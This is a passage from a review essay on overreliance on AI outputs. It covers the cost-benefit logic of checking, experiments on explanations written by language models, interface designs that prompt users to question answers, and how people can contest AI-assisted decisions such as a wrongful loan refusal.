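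Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists the two ratios among three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of them is valid across fields. The ratios also suit the loan officer better than the worker, who asked for a summary to avoid reading the report and so has no first answer to keep or change.

### When a check is worth the effort

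Nobody can check everything. A reasonable rule is to check when

believed chance of error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose the worker thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the summary gets the main finding wrong, and that passing on the mistake would mean a loss of 100, in whatever units they use for time and embarrassment. The expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Rereading the report would take time they value at 5, so it isn't worth doing, but looking up the one page that states the main finding would take time they value at 1, so that is worthwhile. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If looking up the page caught only half of such errors, it would save 1 on average and the worker would break even.

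Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out a cost-benefit account of this kind in words. They argued that people choose, not always consciously, between making an effort and accepting the answer, and that changing the effort required and the rewards should change what they choose. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on cognitive biases.

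In a series of maze studies, participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, which took the most work to solve without help. A written list of moves, which is tedious to follow, led to more overreliance than the highlighting did. In another study, with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

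A simpler explanation helps people catch errors only if it makes the errors visible. The mazes show that people will check an AI's answer if checking is easy enough, but a path through a wall is unusually good evidence that the answer is wrong. The attribution for the applicant's missed payments was also easy to read, but it couldn't reveal that the record was false.

Under this rule, a better model can lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose a worker has 1,000 summaries, each uncaught error causes a loss of 100, and a check costs 5 and always works. If 10 percent of the summaries are wrong, the expected loss from leaving one unchecked is 10, so the worker checks them all for 5,000 and catches every error. If a better model is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the expected loss is 2, so the worker stops checking. This lowers the worker's total cost to 2,000, but colleagues now receive 20 wrong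 summaries instead of none.

That may be a fair trade if the person who skips the check bears the loss, but often somebody else does. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the loan officer 10 in lost commission and the applicant 1,000. If 2 percent of scores are wrong, a check that costs the officer 5 saves her 0.2 on average and saves applicants 20. However good her judgment is, she has no selfish reason to check unless the bank makes checking part of her job or holds her accountable for errors.

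People can also misjudge how often a model makes mistakes. If 2 percent of its summaries contain errors, a worker who carefully checks 50 of them has about a 36 percent chance of finding no errors, and might conclude that the model doesn't make any.

Cues help people focus their checking on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 2 percent of summaries contain an error, each error causes a loss of 100, and checking a summary costs 5. If a warning sign appears on a tenth of the summaries and catches 80 percent of the errors, the error rate among flagged summaries is 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 16 percent. Their expected loss is therefore 16 each, which makes the check worthwhile. For the rest, the expected loss is under 0.5. As models make fewer errors, designers can help more by making checks easier and directing users to the outputs that need checking than by urging them to be careful about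 everything.

### Why workers skip checks

In a survey by Lee and colleagues, respondents gave 936 usable examples of tasks they had done with generative AI at work, and said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59 percent. The survey's definition of critical thinking included setting goals and refining prompts as well as checking outputs.

People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds. They were more likely to report it when they were confident in their own ability to do the task, with roughly 30 percent higher odds per point, and confidence in evaluating the output had a similar association. General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference after the analysis accounted for these judgments about the task.

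The cost rule would predict this, since people who are confident in the AI see a low chance of error, and people who know the subject can check quickly. But the survey can't show which came first. People who think critically may lose confidence in the AI because they keep finding mistakes. The respondents were also describing their own thinking, after reading examples of critical thinking with AI. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the outputs were right, so their results can't show how often people overrelied.

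The reasons people gave are more revealing than the percentages. Among the 319 respondents, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial, 44 lacked time, and 58 had trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject. One salesperson reported having little time to consider the results because of a daily quota that had to be met to avoid the risk of being fired. Someone who wrote marketing copy left the checking to another team. A course in critical thinking would probably not help either much. The salesperson needs more time, and the marketer's employer needs to make sure the other team checks the copy.

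Lee and colleagues also worry that workers who save their critical thinking for high-stakes tasks may be too out of practice to do it well when one arrives. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's older argument that people who hand over routine work to automation lose the skills they need when something goes wrong. The survey didn't test this, but a worker who decides separately whether to check each output would easily miss the risk.

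### Explanations before chatbots

Many researchers hoped that explanations would prevent overreliance, because a bad explanation would alert users to a bad answer, but early results were mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which feature attributions helped people rely appropriately and others in which they did harm. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without explanations.

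Schemmer and colleagues used their two ratios to see what such averages hide. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The reviews were chosen so that the AI judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that verdict, a form of feature attribution.

With the highlighting, people who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent without it. People who had been right kept their answer when the AI was wrong 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent without it, which is not a significant difference. So the explanations reduced underreliance but not overreliance. The two ratios add up to 1.01 without highlighting, about what people would get by switching at random, and 1.08 with it. These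 low totals aren't very surprising, because people judging the reviews alone were right only about 55 percent of the time and had little knowledge they could use to check the AI's answer.

Other kinds of explanation can improve one ratio while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples alongside the AI's advice were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was correct than people who saw feature attributions. But they were less likely to reject its advice when it was wrong than people who got no explanation, so a company that measured only the first effect could report a success.

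### Explanations written by language models

Language models give fluent explanations of their answers without being asked. These explanations usually give reasons to think the answer is correct, and may have little to do with how the model produced it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each. For every question, participants saw a prepared response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

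| What people saw | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. It also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71 percent wanted to ask one when they saw only the answer, compared with 28 percent when they also saw an explanation.

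Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, in groups of 25. Each judged four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
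|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that written reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who read the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same as the group given the two-sided explanation, which Palod and colleagues conclude was the only kind that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided group did accept the smallest share of wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a drop of 7 points could easily be chance. The two-sided explanation is promising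 but needs a bigger trial.

More concerning, people who liked the reasoning judged the answers less accurately. Those who rated it helpful for a given problem accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged correctly 56 percent of the time. Those who found it unhelpful accepted the answer 36 percent of the time and judged correctly 67 percent of the time. People seem to have relied on how well the reasoning read, which was a poor guide to whether it was true.

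More recent results are similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The results in *LLM4Trust* (2026) are more favorable. Its 20 volunteers answered about 29 percent more accurately and were about 25 percent more confident when they had a language model's explanations. But the group was small, and overall accuracy can rise entirely because people follow good advice.

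These experiments also used AI that was wrong far more often than people now expect. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both set accuracy at 50 percent to get enough errors to study. Someone who sees one wrong answer in fifty has less reason to stay alert, and the balance between overreliance and underreliance also changes. If Theta were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw both explanations and sources would answer 0.95 × 79.9 + 0.05 × 23.1 = 77 percent of questions correctly. Those who saw only sources would get 71 percent, despite being better at resisting errors. Copying Theta every time would get 95 percent. Underreliance would then be the bigger problem on trivia that people know little about. The loan officer's situation is different because she can get a payment record that the model has never seen.

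### Sources, contradictions and stated uncertainty

Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. They give people something to check against, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's references.

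*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who are already wary of the AI may be more likely to look for evidence. Still, a designer who wants people to judge for themselves would do better to show them the evidence than to add more explanation.

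Contradictions can also help users spot a wrong answer. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half of South Americans in Brazil. Kim and colleagues found that people still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

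A model can also give users a cue by stating how sure it is. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this with 400 people, who solved logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), they tried highlighting the words the model was unsure of, displaying a permanent disclaimer, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some people became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately. A warning that makes people doubt everything makes them less likely to accept good advice as well as bad. Stated uncertainty helps people judge answers only if it is higher for the wrong ones.

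### Reasoning that leaves things out

A worker who doubts a summary might read the model's written reasoning to see how the model produced it. Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT, and several took its step-by-step answers as an account of how it had worked them out. But written reasoning can omit what the model did, and Palod and colleagues cite studies in which it did not faithfully reflect how models reached their answers. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out still more.

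Written reasoning can still be useful when each step can be tested. If a chatbot shows the sum behind the applicant's score, the officer can redo it and check whether it comes to −0.7, even if the model reached the number some other way. She can't tell from the sum whether the model also considered something else, such as the applicant's postcode.

### When the system is persuasive

People judge an output partly by how convincing it is, and training may make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune models on people's preferences, and that people tend to favor longer, more detailed explanations. Palod and colleagues suspect that such training is why one-sided arguments for an answer won people over in their experiment. People rated these arguments helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other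 kind of explanation, but the group that saw them also accepted the most wrong answers.

A good argument for a true claim should change people's minds, so a user who is persuaded by an answer hasn't necessarily been misled. But the user can't tell whether the answer is right from how persuasive it is. An expert can draw on other knowledge, while the salesperson with a quota and the student facing an exam problem they can't solve may have little else to judge by.

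Doubting an AI system may not protect people much from its influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, and that inconsistent AI advice can still influence people's moral judgments.

Moral questions may have no single correct answer for a user to look up, but a claim about a report's contents does. The worker can check the claim by opening the report, whose text doesn't depend on how eloquent the chatbot is. Persuasion could still affect whether they open it. Suppose an error would cause a loss of 100, and looking up a single page takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. If the chatbot's confident tone lowers the worker's estimate of the chance of error from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the loss they expect falls from 2 to 0.5, and looking up the page no longer seems worthwhile.

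## Interface designs that help people question an output

Designers have tried changing the interface because telling people to be more careful with a chatbot's answers probably wouldn't change their habits for long. An interface can hold back the answer until people have done some thinking, point out where the answer might be weak, or let people ask what the answer is based on. Researchers have run many experiments on holding back the answer and fewer on the other approaches. They mostly describe their goal as reducing overreliance or supporting critical thinking, not as response-ability.

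### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means making people reason about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgments. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues published an influential study that tested it with AI advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), interfaces that withhold information or make people commit to a judgment first have reduced automatic acceptance of AI answers more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

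Having people answer before they see the AI's output helps when they know something that the AI doesn't. At the bank, the loan officer might have to type "lend" or "refuse" before she sees the score of −0.7. If she typed "lend", the disagreement would give her a reason to look again. But she would be reading the same file that the AI used, with its two false missed payments, so she would probably type "refuse" and then take the score as confirmation.

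Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were especially ineffective for people low in "need for cognition", meaning people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing designs do least for the people who most need prompting to question an output.

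*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to writing with a chatbot. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day workweek, using four source summaries. Some wrote without AI and some had an ordinary chatbot. An "unlock" group began with a tutoring chatbot, and their draft had to state a position and a supporting claim before they could switch to a chatbot that would write text for them. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions that it didn't support.

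The unlock group sent an average of 7.7 prompts, compared with 3.4 for people with the ordinary chatbot. Text copied from the AI made up 27 percent of their essays, compared with 47 percent in the ordinary chatbot group. The unlock group spent more time writing and less time judging the passages, so their total time was not significantly different. Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the text-writing chatbot used it.

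Su and colleagues also had a "timed" group, which got the text-writing chatbot after the same delay as somebody in the unlock group, regardless of what they had written. AI text made up 25 percent of their essays, so the drop in copying seems to have come from the tutoring or the delay, not from having to state a position. The timed group did send fewer prompts, 5.4 on average. The comparison is fairly weak because Su and colleagues recruited this group separately instead of assigning people at random, and 34 of its 94 members never got the text-writing chatbot, in 14 cases due to a software fault.

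The results on catching errors are modest. The unlock group judged the passages faster than the timed group and about as accurately, and it was better at classifying the flaws it found. Across the experiment, people correctly flagged only 779 of 1,592 flawed passages (49 percent), even though they could consult the sources.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six smaller obstacles. The 24 participants each wrote eight short paragraphs: one with each obstacle, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one alone. They rated their sense of ownership of each paragraph on a five-point scale, and the paragraphs written with ordinary ChatGPT averaged 2.0.

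| What the design required or changed | Increase in ownership over ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions, in the style of Socrates | 2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Replies are one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Replies vanish after 15 seconds, until the user reveals them again | 1.21 |
| Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
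| Users hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

All six designs increased people's workload, and a paragraph took longer on average with each of them than with no AI. The minimum prompt length more than doubled the time, from 3.15 minutes with ChatGPT to about 6.6. Some people got around the minimum. One padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had already written.

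Of the six designs, the Socratic chatbot had the best results on memory. People who used it scored an average of 0.78 out of 1 for recalling what they had written, compared with 0.38 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for writing alone. Drafting an answer first, the design closest to classic cognitive forcing, made no detectable difference to recall. Chen and Gero didn't test whether any of the designs helped people notice errors.

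Delaying access to the AI can also backfire. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues (2026) in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could make them do worse when they had enough time. If an employer makes a salesperson with a daily quota wait for the AI, the salesperson may think less critically as well as get annoyed.

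The time a forcing step takes for each extra error caught depends heavily on how often the step appears. Suppose a bank officer handles 1,000 files, 20 of which have wrong scores, and notices 30 percent of the errors. A forcing step that takes one minute per file and raises this to 60 percent would catch 6 more errors in 1,000 minutes, or almost three hours for each error. If the step instead appeared only on the tenth of files picked out by a warning sign, and those files contained 80 percent of the errors, it would catch 4.8 more errors in 100 minutes, or about 21 minutes each. The bank would get most of the benefit in a tenth of the time, but only if its warning sign were that accurate.

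### Critiques beside the text

Advait Sarkar and colleagues use *provocation* to mean a short written critique that appears beside an AI suggestion and points out its risks, limits or alternatives. People can ignore it, so it interrupts them less than a locked screen does.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested provocations with 24 people who were shortlisting either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the candidates, and half the participants saw a critique of each criterion. For example, if the AI suggested ranking charities by the amount they had applied for, the critique might be that a larger grant doesn't necessarily do more good.

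People who saw critiques produced more varied shortlists. The median overlap between two people's charity shortlists was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without, where 1 means identical lists. But only six people did each version of each task, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Critiques also made no significant difference to questionnaire scores for reflection or trust.

The evidence for provocations comes from what people said while working and in interviews afterwards, in which Drosos and colleagues found signs of several kinds of critical thinking. How useful people found a critique depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew, whether they felt responsible for the result, and whether the critique suggested something they could do. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether provocations help people catch mistakes.

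Whether people can act on a critique seems especially important. One critique in the paper's example is that detailed proposals don't guarantee success, which is true of every proposal. The worker with a summary would similarly learn little from a note that summaries can omit details, but a note that the report gives different figures for its main finding on pages 12 and 40 would show them where to look.

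In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) made people respond to prompts instead of only reading them. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Other participants got both prompts or neither.

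Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most. But it significantly outperformed only the what-if prompt, and no group relied on wrong drafts significantly less than the group with no prompt.

In the analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people with the assumptions prompt had about 0.45 times the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people with no prompt. But this analysis puts the four groups in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw results. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, when in the raw results they did worse. The analysis may have coded accuracy backwards, which could explain both reversals. If so, the adjusted result would favor the assumptions prompt, but the published figures don't settle the question.

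Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 people show more clearly how the prompts can help. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. When the prompt asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and realized that it relied on information the source document didn't contain. Participants often reopened the source while answering the prompts, including some who had barely looked at it before. Workers need to check the source in this way, and researchers could easily record whether they do in a larger trial.

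### Showing the seams

Most software hides the joins between its parts and data sources. For example, a loan officer might see a single score, with no sign that a company she has never heard of supplied half the data. *Seamful design*, an older idea in research on human-computer interaction, makes these joins visible so that people can use them. Morreale and colleagues describe it as bringing gaps and incongruities to the foreground, so that more than one interpretation remains possible.

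Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Seamful XAI*, applied this idea to explanations. For them, a seam is a mismatch between what the designers of an AI system assumed and what happens when people use it. They propose a procedure for finding seams before they do damage, which would work roughly like this at the bank:

1. The team imagines how the system could fail someone. For example, it might refuse an applicant who has always paid on time.
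2. They trace the failure to a mismatch and locate it in the system's development or use. The designers assumed that the payment feed was accurate, but some lenders report payments late or against the wrong name.
3. They decide which seams to show, to whom, and what that person could do with the information. The officer's screen might give the source and date of each missed payment and say whether anyone had confirmed it.

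An officer who saw "2 missed payments, one source, unconfirmed" would have an obvious reason to ask whether the record was correct. This design probably fits the applicant's case best, because the error came from outside the model.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the procedure with 43 AI practitioners and end users, who worked through a scenario together. It helped them foresee harms and trace their causes. The study does not show whether an officer using the resulting screen would find more false records. The team can also display only the seams it thinks of. If the bank marked every payment record "unconfirmed", officers would soon stop reading the label.

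### Letting people ask back

An interactive explanation lets people change the inputs and see how the output changes. If the officer could edit the applicant's file on a test screen, she could remove the missed payments one at a time and see the score pass 0 only when both were gone. She would learn that the refusal depends on those two records, so it would be worth calling to check them. If the score stayed below 0 whatever she did to the payments, she would not need to call.

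Conversation is more flexible, because people can ask questions that the designers didn't anticipate. But people have to want to ask, and Kim and colleagues found that a fluent explanation makes them less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

For *Can AI explain AI?* (2024), Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues recorded 77 people, mostly in small groups, as they tried to use one AI system to work out how another, unfamiliar one behaved. The unfamiliar system, Artemis, was a simulation on the left of the screen in which cartoon cats gradually learned to dodge falling hotdogs. Users could change four settings, some with opaque names such as "Top K". The other system, Pythia, was a chatbot on the right, built on GPT-4, that had information about Artemis's purpose and design and could draw on its source code.

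Some people used Pythia much as its makers had hoped. Two men read its explanation of the mutation rate, and one suggested that the rate was a sort of randomness factor. Pythia's output also included a question about whether they understood the role of mutation in genetic algorithms. They laughed, admitted that they did "to some extent", and asked it to elaborate.

Others reached false conclusions even though Pythia, which could explain the simulation, was inches away. The reset button restored the default settings and restarted the simulation, but two women decided that it locked in the settings they had chosen, and built a careful experimental routine around that belief. In several sessions, people moved the mouse or pressed the arrow keys, watched the cats, and concluded that they were training the cats. A married couple did consult Pythia, but read out only one clause of its answer and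 took it to mean that the AI was on the cats' side.

Klowait and colleagues conclude that an explainer chatbot only becomes an explainer when people treat it as one. They analyzed conversations closely but didn't count how often people ended up with correct beliefs, so their work doesn't show whether Pythia helped on balance. Some of the trouble also came from the technology of 2023. Pythia took 10 to 30 seconds to answer, while the cats kept moving, and it never spoke first. A current model could watch the screen and tell users that the reset button doesn't do what they think, though it's unclear whether they would welcome the interruption.

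An explainer also can't pass on information it doesn't have. A chatbot that can read the bank's scoring rule but not the payment company's records couldn't tell the officer that the payments were on time.

Designers can also have the AI ask the questions. Drosos and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions instead of statements. In *AI as Extraherics*, Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) propose a general approach in which AI draws out people's thinking. They reviewed 50 papers with prototypes that do this and identified eight strategies, including suggesting several options for the user to choose between. Questions don't suit every user, though. One of Chen and Gero's participants, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, found the Socratic chatbot frustrating.

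### Explanations people can touch

The remaining designs are illustrations, and nobody has tested them on users. They show what explanations could look like if designers followed the theories of Klumbytė, Draude and Morreale.

The cardboard pinball machine that Klumbytė and Draude helped to build represents *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The model gives each candidate word a probability. Setting the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose there are three candidates with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1:

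| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word | 91% | 70% | 52% |
| Second word | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Third word | 2% | 10% | 20% |

In the machine, felt balls stand for the words and wooden pins for the temperature. A player lines up three balls behind a gate, lifts the gate, and sees which ball reaches the bottom first. The middle ball usually wins when there are few pins, but adding pins scatters the balls and makes the result harder to predict. The winning word completes a line of verse such as "a house of ...", a formula borrowed from a 1967 computer poem by the artist Alison Knowles.

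Klumbytė and Draude came to think of a language model as a "probability machine" rather than a search engine. This would be useful for the worker to understand, because it suggests asking for the summary twice and checking any claim that changes. But a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. As the table shows, if the most likely word is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the model produce the mistake 91 percent of the time instead of 70.

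Their other example is an artwork by Mika Satomi made of used stuffed animals filled with conductive wool. When someone squeezes or strokes it, a machine-learning tool turns the touch into eerie, human-sounding vowels. The sensors are unmarked, so players have to learn by feel which touches make which sounds. Klumbytė, who played it, reports developing an intuitive sense of how it worked.

This may well be a real kind of knowledge, which musicians, drivers and people who have used a chatbot every day for a year all have. But the women with the reset button also felt they had worked out the system through practice, and they were wrong. So a test of tangible explanations would have to check what people believe afterwards, for instance by asking them to predict what the instrument will do when they touch a new spot.

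### Competing explanations on one screen

Morreale and colleagues imagine an interface for a system that generates music from written descriptions, which would display several explanations at once and highlight where they differ. In one scenario, a developer wants to know what the model has learned about "sacred" music. She generates a piece from the prompt "a string quartet for a sacred ceremony", then replaces "sacred" with "religious" or removes one region's recordings from the training data. Different listeners annotate the results. Comparing the annotated pieces might reveal that the model adds organs and choirs only when its training data includes music from that region.

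In another scenario, a musician uses three probes, which are small tools that test for a concept inside a model. One labels a passage for strings as the main melody, another as accompaniment and the third as background texture. The interface flags the passage instead of averaging the labels, and the musician has to decide what the disagreement means, perhaps by inventing a new category.

If the bank showed the applicant's comparisons with the average applicant and the richer customer side by side, that wouldn't expose the false record, because both comparisons rely on it. Competing explanations are more useful when they draw on different evidence, such as the bank's file and the applicant's own statement.

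Morreale and colleagues have not built or evaluated the interface. The nearest thing to a test is probably Palod and colleagues' trial of two-sided explanations, which was too small to show whether such explanations help. People may choose the explanation they prefer, and a second explanation may double the reading for someone who barely had time for the first.

### How to tell whether a design worked

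People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether a design helps them question an output. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not make them significantly more accurate. Chen and Gero's participants felt more ownership of a paragraph when they merely had to hold down four keys to see the chatbot's reply. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire on how critically people use AI. It could help researchers find out who already uses AI critically, but it can't show whether a new interface has helped anyone find an error.

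A convincing trial would plant errors in realistic work and record whether people looked at the evidence that could expose the errors, found them, and changed the result. It would also count the correct outputs that people rejected, which the two reliance ratios of Schemmer and colleagues take into account. The planted errors should be about as rare as errors are in practice, so the trial would need to be large.

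The trial should have a comparison group that spends the same extra time without the new design, as Su and colleagues tried to arrange. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the design helped or the extra time did. The trial should run for weeks, so that people have time to find workarounds like padding their prompts with repeated letters. Researchers should report results separately for people who are hurried, inexperienced or reluctant to think hard, because the average could rise even if only people who were already careful improved.

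Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, identified eight standards that students used to judge AI answers, including completeness, practicality and bias as well as accuracy. A summary in which every sentence is true can still leave out the finding that the worker's colleagues most need, so a trial that planted only false sentences would test only part of the skill.

For the loan officer, the trial would also have to include someone from the company that supplied the record of the two missed payments, who can answer her questions about it.

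## Contesting a decision made with AI

If the loan officer doesn't notice the false record, the applicant will have to persuade the bank to correct it. A system and its surrounding procedures have *contestability* if they let people challenge a decision and have someone review it. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as openness and responsiveness to dispute. Contestability is close to the "respond" half of response-ability, but research on it comes mostly from design, human-computer interaction and public law, and has its own vocabulary.

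*Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case much like the applicant's. Kathryn, who has endometriosis, was receiving opioids in hospital when a staff member told her she would get no more, without explaining why. She later discovered that her dogs' opioid prescriptions were on file under her name, which had raised her score on a system that estimates the risk of addiction. The hospital's system came from an outside company that got its data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers, so it was unclear who was responsible for answering her.

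### From the refusal to the reply

In 2021, Lyons and colleagues divided the process of contesting a decision into stages. According to the summary in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025), the organization makes a decision, notifies the person, tells them they can contest it, explains it, gives them a way to start a challenge, and reviews the decision. The organization should also send a reasoned reply, because someone who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone reviewed the decision.

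A loan applicant first has to learn that the bank scored her. If the bank writes only that it can't offer her a loan, she might send a reference from her employer, which is useless against a rule based on income, missed payments and years in a job. The bank needs to tell her in the letter that it used a score and that she can object. Some laws require this kind of notice.

Next she needs grounds. The bank might give her a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Here are three, all correct under its rule:

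- With an income of 47,500, she would have got the loan.
- With eight years in her job, she would have got the loan.
- With no missed payments, she would have got the loan.

The first two would lead her to change her circumstances, and only the third would point her towards the mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations can better serve people who want to contest a decision if they come with additional procedural support. For her, that would mean access to the payment records. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) goes further and proposes that people should have rights to evidence, arguing that explanation isn't enough for contesting a decision.

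She may also need a *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is appropriate under some norm. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) criticizes explainable AI for concentrating on describing how systems work. For example, "Missed payments lowered your score by 1.0" describes what the system did, while "We deduct half a point per missed payment because such borrowers default more often" justifies it. The justification gives her more to argue with, since she could ask to see the default figures or reply that she is unlikely to default despite her missed payments.

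The applicant then has to reach somebody, and a bank can make this difficult with a short deadline, a phone line that nobody answers, or a form that has no space for "your record is false". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends clear rules on who can file, an easy filing process, notice in plain language, and support for the people affected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) points out that many people lack the legal and technical help that a challenge often requires. This applicant needs little help, since she only has to attach her bank statements.

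A failed challenge is probably hardest to notice at the review stage. A reviewer who applies the rule to the same file will get −0.7 again. One who can override the refusal but can't edit the file will get her this loan, but the next lender will still see two missed payments that never happened. She needs a reviewer who will consider new evidence, can change the number of missed payments from 2 to 0, and can make the company behind the data feed correct its own copy. Hirsbrunner and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on the operator of the AI system, which would require the bank to show that she paid late.

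Finally, she needs a reply that gives reasons. "The system declined your application" is a poor reply because people chose the system and its threshold. Alfrink borrows the term "agency laundering" for attributing responsibility to something other than oneself in this way. A good reply would include what the reviewer checked, found and changed, and where she can go if she still disagrees.

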